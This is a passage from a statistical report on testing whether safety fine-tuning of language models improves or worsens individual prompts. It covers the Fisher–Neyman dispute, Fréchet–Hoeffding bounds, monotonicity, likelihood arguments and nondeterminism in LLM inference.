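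With graded scores there are infinitely many possible tables, so Caughey and colleagues use statistics that depend only on the ranks of the scores. To test the claim that at most m prompts gained more than c points, their method makes the assumptions most favorable to the claim. It assumes that the m highest-scoring prompts in the tuned group would have ranked last without the fine-tune, and that every other prompt gained exactly c points. If the tuned group still ranks significantly higher after adjusting for these gains, either the claim is false or the assignment was an unlikely one.

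Repeating this for different values of m and c gives a lower limit for every quantile of the individual effects, such as the largest, the tenth largest and the median. All the limits hold simultaneously at the stated confidence level, so the tester doesn't need to correct for examining many quantiles. But the limits for small or negative effects are often uninformative.

Caughey and colleagues applied the method to a study of chromosome damage from benzene. The study compared 20 exposed shoe workers with 20 unexposed people who lived nearby, and measured the percentage of each person's cells that had gaps in their chromosomes. At 90% confidence, the largest effect of exposure was at least 14.2 percentage points. At least 15 of the 40 people would have more cells with gaps if exposed than if not, and for at least 9 of them the increase would be at least 5 points. The minimum number of people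 affected was 6 for chromosome breaks and 2 for rearrangements.

Exposure to benzene was not randomized, so the analysis matched workers and neighbors on age, smoking and alcohol, and then assumed that exposure was as good as random. If the two groups differed in some other way that affects chromosomes, the stated confidence is too high. A developer who randomly assigns prompts does not have this problem.

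These minimums can be far below the true numbers. In one simulation by Caughey and colleagues, a treatment raised the outcome by 2 for 114 of 120 units and lowered it by 50 for the other 6, so the average effect was −0.6. The 90% lower limit on the number of units that benefited averaged about 36 and never went much above 60. That limit is still useful, because someone looking only at the average would have thought the treatment harmful.

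The limits also depend heavily on the statistic. For the benzene study, Caughey and colleagues preferred the Stephenson rank statistic, which looks at every possible set of ten units and counts those in which a treated unit has the highest outcome, making it sensitive to a few very large effects. The lower limit for the largest effect was 14.2 points with this statistic and 11.3 with the ordinary difference in means. *Randomization Tests for Distributions of Individual Treatment Effects via Combined Rank Statistics* (Kim, Su and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzes a randomized trial of a teacher training program. One rank statistic suggested that only a small minority of the trained teachers had benefited, while a test combining several suggested that about half had. The combined test also removes the temptation to try several statistics and report the most impressive result.

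Su and Li (2022), in *Treatment Effect Quantiles in Stratified Randomized Experiments and Matched Observational Studies*, extend the method to stratified experiments, which randomize separately within groups of similar units. A developer could use self-harm prompts, weapons prompts and so on as the groups. Chen, Li and Zhang (2023), in *The role of randomization inference in unraveling individual treatment effects*, tighten the method's limits and apply it to early trials of HIV vaccines, where some participants respond strongly and others hardly at all. They explain that the original method is overcautious because it assumes that the units with the largest effects all ended up in the treated group, which randomization makes unlikely.

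Such refinements can tighten the limits only as far as the separate distributions of Y(1) and Y(0) permit. *Sharp Design-based Inference for Quantiles of Individual Treatment Effects* (Du and Li, 2026) shows that with a suitable statistic, the limits become that tight in a large experiment.

### Testing for worsened prompts

The rejections discussed so far have all been evidence of improvement. A developer worried about damage needs to test the opposite bounded null, that no prompt worsened. Caughey and colleagues note that rejecting this null shows that the treatment is not a Pareto improvement, the economists' term for a change that helps someone and hurts nobody.

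The procedure is the same with the direction reversed. The p-value is now the share of assignments in which the tuned group does at least as badly as it actually did. In the ten-prompt example, the tuned group did as well as possible, so all 252 assignments count and the p-value is 1. In the running example, the p-value is above 0.999. Neither result is evidence that no prompt worsened, because a low p-value would require the tuned group to do worse than the base group, and in both examples it did better.

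In the population from the previous section where the fine-tune improved 180 of the 2,000 prompts and worsened 100, the tuned model's expected lead is 4 points, with a true standard error of 0.88 points. The reversed test would reject at the 0.05 level only if the tuned model came out about 2 points behind. The chance of this is less than one in a billion, even though the null is false for 100 prompts.

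No better statistic is available for pass/fail outcomes, because every statistic comes down to the number of safe outcomes in the tuned group. The theorem of Sudijono and colleagues implies that, with equal groups, the reversed test is also a valid test of the hypothesis that the average effect is zero or positive. If the average effect is positive, that hypothesis is true, so the test can reject at most 5% of the time, no matter how many prompts worsened. The reversed test is therefore useless for finding damage behind an average gain, because of the same property that made the original test more informative about improvement.

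Tests of the sharp null are more promising when scores are graded. A positive average effect is then possible even when most individual effects are negative, as Du and Li point out. Caughey and colleagues simulated experiments on 120 units, looking for positive effects when the average effect was zero or negative. The difference in means had almost no power to detect them, but the Stephenson statistic often had power, especially when effects varied a lot. Reversed to look for negative effects, the Stephenson statistic could detect a fine-tune that raises the average score while making a few responses much worse than anything the base model produces. It would be much less useful if the worsened responses were only moderately bad, because they would be hard to distinguish from the base model's own bad responses.

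A developer with only pass/fail outcomes can run the reversed test on a narrower set of prompts. If the fine-tune helps with openly harmful requests but worsens more ambiguous requests than it improves, a test on the ambiguous requests alone may detect the damage. The developer has to choose the category before looking at the results, or correct for the number of categories tried. Even then, the test can only detect harm in a category where worsened prompts outnumber improved ones.

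## Can the two tests disagree, and which null should be tested?

The two tests can give different results on the same data, even though the sharp null implies the average null, and evidence against the average null should therefore also count against the sharp null. Suppose a developer tests 40 prompts, 20 per model, and the tuned model responds safely to 19 while the base model responds safely to 14. The two-sided p-value is about 0.03 from Neyman's test and about 0.09 from Fisher's. At the usual threshold of 0.05, the developer rejects the hypothesis of no average effect but not the hypothesis of no effect on any prompt.

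### The 1935 dispute

In 1935 Neyman presented a paper on agricultural experiments to the Royal Statistical Society, criticizing the usual analysis of the Latin square, a design Fisher had promoted. The experimenter divides a field into a grid and plants each variety once in every row and once in every column, so that no variety gets more than its share of fertile ground. Fisher's standard test compares the variation between the varieties' mean yields with the variation left over after accounting for rows, columns and varieties. A large ratio is evidence that the varieties differ.

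Neyman calculated the expected size of both kinds of variation when the varieties have the same average yield over the whole field but different yields on particular plots. He concluded that in a Latin square the leftover variation would tend to be too small, so the test might find differences where none existed on average. He thought the bias was probably negligible in practice.

Fisher replied that he had hoped for a paper on a subject "with which the author was fully acquainted". He conceded that Neyman's question might be more important than his own, but said Neyman had misunderstood what the test was for, and the two men never reconciled.

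Sabbaghi and Rubin (2014), in *Comments on the Neyman-Fisher Controversy and Its Consequences*, showed that Neyman had mistakenly left out a term for how much the differences between varieties change from row to row and column to column. With the term restored, the leftover variation in a Latin square can be larger or smaller, on average, than the variation between varieties. In one invented 3-by-3 field the two expected values are 252 and 172, and in another they are 5.0 and 6.8. Fisher had objected to one of the faulty equations at the meeting but did not identify the missing term.

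Even the correct averages would not have shown how often the test rejects. Sabbaghi and Rubin describe a 4-by-4 field in which two plots yield 1 and the other fourteen yield 0, whatever the experimenter plants. The two kinds of variation are equal on average, so the test is sound by Neyman's criterion, but it never rejects at the 0.05 level.

Neyman was still right to ask whether a test designed for the sharp null can be trusted when only the average null is true.

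### Rejecting only the average null

Ding simulated two experiments, each with 100 units and continuous outcomes. He fixed the potential outcomes, drew 1,000 random assignments for each experiment, and ran both tests at the 0.05 level every time.

| Result | Equal groups (50 treated, 50 untreated) | Unequal groups (70 treated, 30 untreated) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither test rejects | 488 | 930 |
| Both tests reject | 497 | 8 |
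| Only Neyman's test rejects | 15 | 62 |
| Only Fisher's test rejects | 0 | 0 |

With unequal groups, Neyman's test rejected its null in 7.0% of assignments, and Fisher's test rejected its null in 0.8%. Fisher's sharp null was false in this experiment, but the test rejected it less often than the 5% allowed for a true null.

The two tests use the same difference in means but compare it with different amounts of chance variation. In large experiments, the variances are approximately

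Neyman's test: S₁²/N₁ + S₀²/N₀

Fisher's test: S₁²/N₀ + S₀²/N₁ + (average effect)²/N

Fisher's test reassigns the observed outcomes as if the treatment had made no difference, so each reassigned group mixes treated and untreated outcomes, mostly from the larger group. If that group's outcomes vary more, they make the smaller group's mean much less stable, which is why the group sizes swap places in the formula. The difference between the treated and untreated means also widens the mixture's spread, which explains the last term. A real average effect therefore makes Fisher's test somewhat less sensitive.

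In Ding's unequal experiment, the outcomes had a standard deviation of about 0.5 in the treated group and 0.25 in the untreated group. The treated group was also larger, so the standard error was higher for Fisher's test (about 0.10) than for Neyman's (about 0.075). Ding points out that if Neyman's test used the true standard error instead of the usual overestimate, cases where only Neyman's test rejects would be even more common, so the overestimate does not explain the disagreement.

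In the running example, with 1,000 prompts per model, the standard error is 1.210 points for Neyman's test and 1.213 for Fisher's. Both tests easily reject their null hypotheses. Ding quotes the statistician Paul Rosenbaum's view that in most cases the disagreement is "entirely without technical consequence". This is correct for a large safety test with equal groups.

The gap can be much wider when an experiment varies several things at once. Ding analyzed data from Harvard students who timed two flights of each of 16 paper helicopter designs, which varied in paper, paperclip, wing length and fold. Of the 15 effects of these features and their combinations, seven were significant at the 0.05 level by Neyman's method and two by Fisher's. Under Fisher's sharp null, no feature affects any flight, so his test counts the real effects of the other features as chance variation. A developer who varied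 the fine-tune, the system prompt and the sampling settings in one experiment would have the same problem.

### Why the results do not contradict each other

Ding calls the disagreement a paradox, but failing to reject a hypothesis is not the same as accepting it. The results would contradict each other only if the tester concluded both that the average effect is not zero and that every individual effect is zero, and Fisher's test never supports the second conclusion. A tester who has good grounds to reject the average null can conclude that at least one outcome changed, because the average effect would be zero if every individual effect were zero. This holds even if Fisher's test does not provide enough evidence of a change.

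In the 40-prompt example, the developer should rely on Fisher's p-value of 0.09, because Neyman's test uses a bell-curve approximation and seven unsafe responses are too few for it. If the fine-tune changed nothing, so that the same seven prompts would get unsafe responses from either model, Neyman's test would reject in about 9% of assignments instead of the intended 5%. The developer should have chosen Fisher's test in advance, since picking the smaller of two p-values makes false rejections more likely.

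### Too many rejections with graded scores

Fisher's test can also reject too often if the tester treats it as a test of the average null. This happens when the smaller group has more variable outcomes.

Suppose a judge gives each response a graded harm score, and the developer runs the tuned model on only 200 prompts and the base model on the other 1,800. Over all 2,000 prompts, the two models would have the same average score, but the standard deviation would be 2 for the tuned model and 1 for the base model, because fine-tuning made many responses slightly less harmful and a few much more harmful. Neyman's standard error is about 0.14. Fisher's test works as if the standard error were about 0.085, because it in effect divides each group's variance by the other group's size, so it rejects whenever the group averages differ by more than about 0.17. A gap at least that large could arise by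 chance in up to about one test in four.

Rejecting the sharp null is correct here, since the scores could not have become more spread out unless some of them changed. Concluding that the average changed would be a mistake. If the observed difference happened to favor the fine-tune, the developer could report that it had reduced harm when the true average was the same and the worst responses had become worse.

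Wu and Ding (2018), in *Randomization Tests for Weak Null Hypotheses in Randomized Experiments*, correct this by using a *studentized* statistic, which is the difference in means divided by Neyman's standard error. The tester computes this ratio for the observed data, then recalculates both the difference and the standard error for every reassignment in Fisher's procedure. The p-value is the share of reassignments whose ratio is at least as large as the observed one.

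In a large experiment, the reassigned ratios follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, however variable each group is. If the average null is true, the observed ratio has a standard deviation of at most 1, because Neyman's standard error is either accurate or too large. The test therefore wrongly rejects the average null at most about 5% of the time. It remains exact for the sharp null in experiments of any size. With this test, the developer in the harm-score example would need a gap of about 0.28 to reject.

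The guarantee for the average null requires reasonably large groups. In Wu and Ding's simulations with three or four treatments, it failed badly with groups of 5 and came much closer to holding with groups of 20. Making the groups equal also solves the problem when there are two treatments, because swapping equal group sizes changes nothing, but it doesn't when there are three or more. A developer comparing three versions of a model on graded scores should therefore use the studentized test even if each version answers the same number of prompts.

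This fault doesn't arise with pass/fail outcomes, because their average determines their variance. If a model is safe on a proportion p of prompts, the variance is approximately p(1 − p). When the average null is true, both models have the same p and therefore the same variance, so swapping the group sizes makes no difference. The plain test is then valid for the average null in a large experiment, even with 200 prompts in one group and 1,800 in the other.

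This applies only to the hypothesis of no difference. The developer might instead want to rule out that the tuned model is 2 points less safe. Under that hypothesis, the original model might be safe on 90% of prompts and the tuned model on 88%, which gives variances of 0.090 and 0.106. Wu and Ding recommend the studentized statistic in general, partly because of such cases.

### Which null is worth testing?

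Neyman defended the average null at the 1935 meeting on practical grounds. He said it was "immaterial whether any two varieties react a little differently" to local differences in the soil, because what matters in agriculture is the yield of a larger field. A developer who must choose one model for all users is in a similar position. But a safe answer to one user does not make up for a dangerous answer to another in the way that a good plot can make up for a poor one.

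The statistician Andrew Gelman, in the blog post *In which I side with Neyman over Fisher*, argues that a null hypothesis "in nontrivial problems can never be true anyway". He would rather estimate the average effect without assuming that the effect is the same for everyone. His argument against the sharp null is convincing for a safety fine-tune, which almost certainly changes the outcome on some prompt. The developer therefore learns little from rejecting the sharp null. A failure to reject it probably means that the test was too small, or that improved and worsened prompts offset each other.

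Fisher may not have cared much about the sharp null. *Inference from randomized factorial experiments* (2017), a reply to Ding, argues that Fisher usually assumed a treatment adds the same amount to every unit. Under that assumption, the average null and the sharp null are equivalent. The assumption might be a fair approximation for crop yields, but it is almost never right for pass/fail outcomes.

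The statistician Stephen Senn objects to the average null instead. In the comments on Gelman's post, he calls it absurd to suppose that effects vary from patient to patient and yet cancel exactly. He imagines two groups of patients, each with varied effects that average zero. A third group drawn at random from both will almost certainly have an average effect other than zero. Likewise, if a fine-tune improves 180 prompts in a test set and worsens 180 by the same amount, adding one more improved prompt makes the average null false.

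Another commenter replies that the average null is still useful as a boundary. In a one-sided test of whether a new treatment is better on average than the old one, an average effect of exactly zero is the borderline case. This seems a good answer to Senn, because a developer can want evidence against "no safer on average" without believing that gains and losses cancel exactly.

Other statisticians defend the sharp null as a first question, because rejecting it shows that the treatment does something, which is a reason to find out what. *Studentized sensitivity analysis for the sample average treatment effect* (Fogarty, 2016) quotes Rosenbaum on this point: "the variation we do not fathom today we intend to decipher tomorrow". A developer already knows that the fine-tune did something across the whole test set, so the question is more useful for prompts the fine-tune was not meant to affect.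 If the developer trained the model only on self-harm conversations, its outcomes on requests about weapons might be unchanged, and a rejection there would be worth investigating. Graded scores would be better for this, since a pass/fail test can easily miss changes in opposite directions.

David Cox wrote in 1958, in a passage that Sabbaghi and Rubin quote, that if effects vary substantially from unit to unit, the average "may in such cases not be too helpful". He said that experimenters who suspect systematic variation should design the experiment to detect and explain it. Safety fine-tuning clearly gives reason to suspect such variation, because training a model to refuse harmful requests can also change how it handles innocent or ambiguous ones.

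When deciding whether to release a model, it is better to test the one-sided average null and report a confidence interval for the size of the gain. But this does not answer Cox's objection, because neither the test nor the interval shows how many prompts the fine-tune made worse.

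## How many prompts could have become less safe while the average rose?

In the running example, the proportion of safe outcomes rose from 90% to 94%. The share of prompts that became less safe could be anywhere from 0% to 6%. Testing more prompts in the same way cannot narrow this range, but knowing what kind of request each prompt contains sometimes can, and so can assumptions about how the two models' outcomes are related.

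### Limits from the two safety rates

As before, each prompt has one fixed outcome under each model, and the tester sees only one of them. Suppose for now that the tester knows both models' safety rates exactly. The base model is safe on the prompts that are safe under both models and on the worsened ones. The tuned model is safe on the prompts that are safe under both models and on the improved ones. So

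base rate = share safe under both + fraction worsened

tuned rate = share safe under both + fraction improved

A prompt can worsen only if the base model was safe on it, so the fraction worsened cannot exceed the base rate. The tuned model must also be unsafe on it, so the fraction worsened cannot exceed 1 minus the tuned rate. Subtracting one equation from the other shows that the fraction worsened equals the fraction improved plus the base rate minus the tuned rate. Since the fraction improved cannot be negative, a fall in the safety rate means that at least that share of prompts worsened. Together,

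max(0, base rate − tuned rate) ≤ fraction worsened ≤ min(base rate, 1 − tuned rate)

These are the Fréchet–Hoeffding limits. For rates of 90% and 94%, the fraction of prompts that worsened lies between 0 and 6%. The fraction that improved is always four points higher, so it lies between 4% and 10%. Out of 2,000 prompts, 0 to 120 worsened and 80 to 200 improved. At the upper limit, the base model would have been safe on every prompt that the tuned model gets wrong.

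This calculation requires only two published scores. The table shows the results for three categories from OpenAI's October 2025 update, assuming that the scores are exact rates and that each prompt has one fixed outcome per model.

| Category | Old score | New score | Worsened | Improved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm instructions | 0.805 | 0.890 | 0 to 11.0% | 8.5 to 19.5% |
| Mental health emergencies | 0.273 | 0.926 | 0 to 7.4% | 65.3 to 72.7% |
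| Extremism | 0.933 | 0.925 | 0.8 to 7.5% | 0 to 6.7% |

In all three categories, the upper limit on the share of prompts that became less safe is the new model's failure rate, so a large average gain does not rule out some prompts becoming less safe. The score for mental health emergencies rose by 65 points, yet up to 7.4% of those prompts could have worsened, almost as high as the limit in the category where the score fell.

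These rates are estimates. With 1,000 prompts per model, the tuned model's failure rate of 6% has a standard error of about 0.75 points if the prompts are a random sample, so the true upper limit could plausibly be 7.5%. More prompts would reduce this error but would not narrow the range.

### Narrowing the range with known features

A quantity is *identified* if unlimited data of the kind collected would determine it. A randomized test identifies the average effect. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, proves that the test identifies the fraction of prompts worsened only if the tester can sort the prompts by known features into groups in which at least one of the models has the same outcome on every prompt. Real categories of prompts are rarely that uniform. If the base model is safe on every prompt in a group, for example, the worsened prompts are the ones on which the tuned model is unsafe.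 If the tuned model is safe on every prompt in a group, none worsened.

Even so, features can narrow the range. The tester works out the limits separately for each group and then averages them, giving larger groups more weight:

lower limit = average over groups of max(0, base rate − tuned rate)

upper limit = average over groups of min(base rate, 1 − tuned rate)

Kallus proves that these limits are sharp, which here means that no narrower range is possible from the same information.

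Suppose that half of the prompts in the running example are openly harmful requests (category A) and half are ambiguous ones (category B).

| | Category A | Category B | All prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe under base model | 85% | 95% | 90% |
| Safe under tuned model | 99% | 89% | 94% |
| Worsened | 0 to 1% | 6 to 11% | 3 to 6% |
| Improved | 14 to 15% | 0 to 5% | 7 to 10% |

The overall rates are still 90% and 94%, but now at least 3% of the prompts, or 60 out of 2,000, must have worsened. The large gain in category A hid the loss in category B. This loss is unlikely to be due to chance, because with 500 prompts per model in category B, a fall of six points is about 3.5 standard errors. The 95% confidence interval for the 3% minimum runs from about 1.3% to 4.7%.

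Using features can never widen the range, because any set of outcomes that matches the rates in every category also matches the overall rates. The lower limit rises when the tuned model is safer in some categories and less safe in others. The upper limit stayed at 6% in this example because the tuned model's failure rate was the smaller of the two numbers in both categories.

To lower the upper limit, the tester needs a category of prompts on which both models usually fail. Suppose 100 of the 2,000 prompts are expert jailbreaks, written to get around safety training, and the base model is safe on 10 of them and the tuned model on 40. The tuned model fails on 60 of these prompts, but at most 10 can have worsened, because the base model was safe on only 10. If the overall rates are still 90% and 94%, the tuned model also fails on 60 of the other 1,900 prompts. At most 70 prompts can then have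 worsened, so the upper limit falls from 6% to 3.5%.

Kallus applied the method to a French experiment on job counseling for unemployed people. Switching from private to public counseling slightly raised the average chance of finding work within six months. The lower limit on the fraction of people harmed by the switch was zero without information about the participants, but using information recorded before the program started raised both the limit and the lower end of its confidence interval above zero. This is good evidence that the switch would harm some people, even though the participants' characteristics did not predict their outcomes very well.

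If a developer splits 2,000 prompts into 200 categories, the tuned model will score lower in some of them by chance. Adding up only those losses would give a positive lower limit on the damage even if the fine-tune changed nothing. Kallus avoids this by using one part of the data to learn which features predict negative effects and another part to measure those effects. If the first step gets the features wrong, the limits are wider than necessary but usually still valid.

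The limits do not show which prompts in category B became less safe, but a developer who can recognize the category may not need to know. Sending category A prompts to the tuned model and category B prompts to the base model would raise the overall safety rate to 97%. At most 0.5% of prompts would be less safe than with the base model alone.

### Assumptions about how the outcomes are related

Neyman had no way to calculate r, the correlation between the yields of two varieties on the same plot. The same missing number determines the fraction worsened. In *Quantifying Individual Risk for Binary Outcomes* (2024), Wu, Ding and colleagues use the relationship

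fraction worsened = p₀(1 − p₁) − r × √[p₀(1 − p₀) × p₁(1 − p₁)]

where p₀ is the base rate, p₁ is the tuned rate and r is the correlation between the two outcomes across prompts. For the running example, this is 5.4% minus r times 7.1%. The two rates allow r to be anything from −0.08, when 6% of prompts worsened, to 0.76, when none did. If r is 0.5, the fraction worsened is 1.8%.

Wu and colleagues suggest that experts can often give a rough range for r, or at least its sign. In medicine, r is usually positive because a patient's general health affects the outcome under either treatment. It is probably positive for prompts too, since the tuned model is a modified version of the base model and a prompt that is hard for one is probably hard for the other. But assuming only that r is positive lowers the upper limit from 6% to 5.4%. If a developer could argue that r is at least 0.5, the limit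 would fall to 1.8%.

An assumption about r can also raise the lower limit. When the average effect is positive, the Fréchet–Hoeffding lower limit is always zero, which rules nothing out. If r is at most 0.6, at least 1.1% of the prompts in the running example must have worsened. In either case, the developer needs evidence from outside the split test to justify the value of r.

### Assuming that no prompt worsened

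The most convenient assumption, which statisticians call monotonicity, is that no prompt worsened. Kawakami and Tian (2026), in *Identification and Bounding of Joint Expectation over Potential Outcomes*, also consider a weaker version, in which either no prompt worsened or no prompt improved. If the average rose, some prompts must have improved, so the two versions are equivalent.

If no prompt worsened, the two rates determine all four counts. In the running example, 1,800 prompts would be safe under both models, 120 would be unsafe under both, and 80 would improve. The tester could also fill in the hidden outcome for 960 of the 2,000 prompts. The tuned model would be safe on the 900 of the base model's prompts that got a safe result, and the base model would have been unsafe on the 60 of the tuned model's prompts that got an unsafe one. Of the 100 prompts on which the base model was unsafe,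 the tuned model would be safe on about 40, but the tester could not say which ones.

The assumption matters most to a developer who thinks that making one prompt unsafe is worse than failing to fix another. In *Starting Small* (2024), Christy and Kowalski consider a decision maker for whom harming one person counts twice as much as helping one. By that standard, the net benefit of the fine-tune is the fraction improved minus twice the fraction worsened. In the running example, this is 4% minus the fraction worsened, which could be anything from +4% to −2%, so the developer can't tell whether to release the model. If no prompt worsened, the net benefit is 4% and the decision is easy. *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss* (Koch and Imai, 2025) shows that with pass/fail outcomes and monotonicity, a tester can estimate the net benefit under any such weighting of harms and benefits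 from ordinary data.

A split test can refute the assumption that no prompt worsened, but it cannot confirm it. As Chen, Roth and Spiess (2025) note in *Testing Monotonicity in a Finite Population*, the average effect cannot be negative if no unit worsened. A clear fall in the average, either overall or in one category, therefore shows that some prompts worsened, as in category B above. If the tuned model does at least as well in every category, it is possible that no prompts worsened, but unless the rates are extreme, it is also possible that some did. The developer might still have other reasons to believe the assumption, such as a training method designed to limit the number of worsened prompts.

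Kawakami and Tian think the weaker version is plausible when two treatments differ only in strength, like two doses of a drug. Safety training might work like a stronger dose for openly harmful requests, if all it does is make refusals more likely. The weaker version is less plausible when a user hints at suicide, because a model that is more reluctant to discuss the subject may no longer offer help.

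The assumption can also fail for a reason that should not worry anyone. In *Russian roulette* (2024), Gelman and Mikhaeil compare a game with a one-in-six chance of death to one with a one-in-seven chance. The second game is safer for every player. Yet if each player has a fixed outcome in each game, and the two outcomes are unrelated, about 12% of players (5/6 × 1/7) would survive the first game and die in the second. It would be odd to say the switch harmed them, since the result of each spin has nothing to do with the player. Gelman and Mikhaeil suggest replacing each fixed outcome with a probability.

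The same thing can happen with a language model, because every run is random. Suppose the fine-tune raised the chance of a safe response from 90% to 94% on every prompt. With one independent run from each model, 5.4% of prompts would still have a safe outcome under the base model and an unsafe one under the tuned model. The limits in this section apply to outcomes of single runs, so some prompts may count as worsened only by chance.

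### Evidence from the random assignment itself

Christy and Kowalski (2026) make the strongest challenge to these limits. They argue in *Counting Defiers* that a randomized experiment contains some further evidence about its own participants. ("Defiers" are the people this report would call worsened.) They imagine a doctor with six patients who smoke. The doctor randomly picks three and offers to pay them if they quit. Two of these three quit, and so does one of the other three.

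The estimated quit rates are four out of six with payment and two out of six without it. By the Fréchet–Hoeffding limits, between zero and two patients would quit only if they were not paid, so three populations match these rates. There are 20 ways to choose which three of the six patients to pay, and the *likelihood* of a population is the share of these assignments that would have given the result the doctor saw.

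| Would quit either way | Only if paid | Only if not paid | Would never quit | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 8/20 |
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 6/20 |
| 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 12/20 |

In the population with no harmed patients, the paid group must contain one patient of each of the three types. There are two patients of each type, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible groups.

With one harmed patient, six possible paid groups give the doctor's result. Three of them contain the patient who would quit either way, the one who would never quit, and one of the three patients who would quit only if paid. The other three groups contain the harmed patient and two of the three patients who would quit only if paid.

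With two harmed patients, the paid group must contain two of the four who would quit only if paid and one of the two who would quit only if not paid. This can happen in 6 × 2 = 12 ways.

All three populations have the same average effect, but the one with the most harm has the highest likelihood. In that population, payment reverses what every patient does, so the number of quitters in one group determines the number in the other. Only three results are possible, and the doctor saw the most likely one. The population with no harmed patients could have produced seven different results, so the one the doctor saw was less likely.

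This evidence is weak, as Christy and Kowalski say. A doctor who first considered the three populations equally likely would now give a probability of 46% to the one with two harmed patients and 31% to the one with none. A population in which payment changes nothing, because three patients would quit either way and three never would, has a likelihood of 9/20, higher than that of two of the three populations in the table. The evidence also concerns only these six patients. If they are a random sample from a very large population, the result contains no information about that population beyond the two rates.

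Evidence about how many prompts became less safe stays weak even with more data. Christy and Kowalski analyzed a trial that offered payment to half of 612 pregnant smokers, in which 23% of those offered payment and 8% of the others quit. The most likely number of women harmed was zero, but the 95% range ran from 0 to 71, or 12% of the women. In the running example, the observed result is about 1.5 times as likely if no prompt became less safe as if 100 did, according to the bell-curve approximation that Chen and colleagues used. With ten times as many prompts and the same percentages, the ratio would still be about 1.5.

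Chen and colleagues also show that the most likely population is a poor guide to the true one. In a large experiment, it almost always lies at one end of the Fréchet–Hoeffding range, and which end depends only on the two rates, not on how many prompts became less safe. If both rates are above half, or both are below, the estimated fraction worsened is close to zero. If the base model's rate is below half and the tuned model's is above, the estimate is close to the upper limit.

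For the running example, the method would therefore estimate that almost no prompts worsened, even if 100 had. If OpenAI's scores had come from split tests, it would estimate almost no damage on self-harm instructions, where both scores were above 0.5, but the maximum possible damage on mental health emergencies, only because the score crossed 0.5. Christy and Kowalski report a similar jump for the smoking trial. If 85 more women had quit in each group, the average effect would have been the same, but the estimated share harmed would have been 36% instead of zero.

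This is a reason to be careful with their analysis of a 28-patient trial of vitamin C for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The trial found a large reduction in deaths, but ten later, larger trials had mixed results. In *Starting Small*, Christy and Kowalski calculate that the most likely population had 21 patients whom the vitamin would save and 7 whom it would kill, and they suggest this harm as an explanation for the mixed results. But in that population, 75% of patients would survive with the vitamin and 25% without it. Because one rate is above half and the other is below, the method would indicate harm in a large trial whether or not there was any.

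Significance tests are also poor at detecting whether a treatment helped some units and harmed others. Chen and colleagues looked for the best possible test for this, allowing a 5% rate of false alarms. For 30 units split evenly between two treatments, the highest chance of detection was 31%, in a population with 18 units harmed and 12 helped. The same test had no chance of detecting this if 17 were harmed and 13 helped. With 100 units, of which at least five were harmed and at least five helped, the chance of detection averages at most 5.06% over similar populations, barely above the false alarm rate.

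They also construct prior beliefs under which no experimental result would change the probability that the treatment helped some units and harmed others. Christy and Kowalski reply that such beliefs are extremely unusual, because they assign zero probability to many possible populations. They add that they are choosing the most likely population, not testing a hypothesis, and that weak evidence is still better than none. Their point about the unusual beliefs is convincing, but a likelihood ratio of 1.5 is too small for a developer to decide whether a fine-tune is safe to release.

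The two sides agree on the mathematics. Chen and colleagues prove that a tester who could repeat the random assignment many times on the same units would eventually learn all four counts. But a patient goes through a trial only once, so the tester has one assignment to learn from. A language model can answer the same prompt again, and a developer who runs both models on every prompt can see a pair of outcomes for each.

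## Can the effect on one prompt be observed by running both models on it?

If each model always gave the same response to the same prompt, running each once would show the effect on that prompt. In practice, responses vary from run to run, so the developer has to estimate the effect by running each model many times and comparing how often each responds safely. This estimate does not show how any particular run would have turned out under the other model.

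### If responses were perfectly repeatable

*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) points out that nobody can draw several independent outcomes from one person, because people cannot completely forget their earlier thoughts and doctors cannot undo a treatment. A developer can draw them from a language model, because answering a prompt doesn't change the model and a new conversation contains nothing from the previous one. The developer can present the same prompt to the same model under the same conditions, and so doesn't have to assume, as the man with two headaches did, that the second occasion was like the first.

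If decoding, the process of choosing the words of a response, were perfectly repeatable, each prompt would have one fixed outcome under each model, and the shared design would reveal both. In the running example, the developer would have the complete table of potential outcomes for 1,000 prompts. If 60 prompts went from unsafe to safe and 20 went the other way, the average effect on these prompts would be exactly 4 points, with no standard error. The fraction worsened would be 2%, whereas the split design could show only that it was between 0 and 6%.

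A single prompt on which the two models' results differed would refute the sharp null without a p-value, and the developer would know which prompt it was. The developer would need statistics only to draw conclusions about prompts outside the test.

### Can a developer turn the randomness off?

The usual way to make a model repeat its response to a prompt is to lower the *temperature*, which controls how randomly the software chooses words. At temperature zero, the software always picks the most probable next token (a word or word fragment), a method called greedy decoding. In theory, the model then gives the same response every time, but in practice it often doesn't.

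Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the problem to rounding. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the order of additions can affect a sum. For example, a computer evaluates (0.1 + 10^20) - 10^20 as 0, but 0.1 + (10^20 - 10^20) as 0.1. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. The same request can therefore produce slightly different probabilities at busy and quiet times. When two tokens are almost equally probable, this difference can change which one ranks higher, and the rest of the response continues from a different text.

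The laboratory generated 1,000 responses to one prompt at temperature zero. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) reports 80 distinct responses, all identical for the first 102 tokens. When the software did the additions in the same order regardless of batch size, all 1,000 responses were identical. Slides from UNC Charlotte identify the model as Qwen3-235B, which has 235 billion parameters, so the problem can occur in large models.

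A different batch only sometimes produces a different response. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes running one prompt on the smaller Qwen3-8B, first alone and then in four kinds of batch. Only the batch of eight gave a different response, starting at the 58th token. Hardware can also affect the response. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared greedy decoding across 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. One reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics test had a standard deviation of up to 9% across them. Calculating with more digits removed almost all of this variation.

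Most changes in wording don't change the safety outcome. In *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving*, Kadadekar (2026) varied the batch for three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters at temperature zero. An automatic scorer recorded a change in 0.51% of safety outcomes, but a manual review of 63 recorded changes found that only 17 were real. The rest were scoring errors, such as counting a reworded refusal as a new outcome. This puts the true rate at about 0.16%. Across a larger set of 15 models, the uncorrected rate ranged from 0 to 2.39%. When Kadadekar reran 55 cases in which the score had changed, 22 changed again with standard software and none did with software that is insensitive to batch size.

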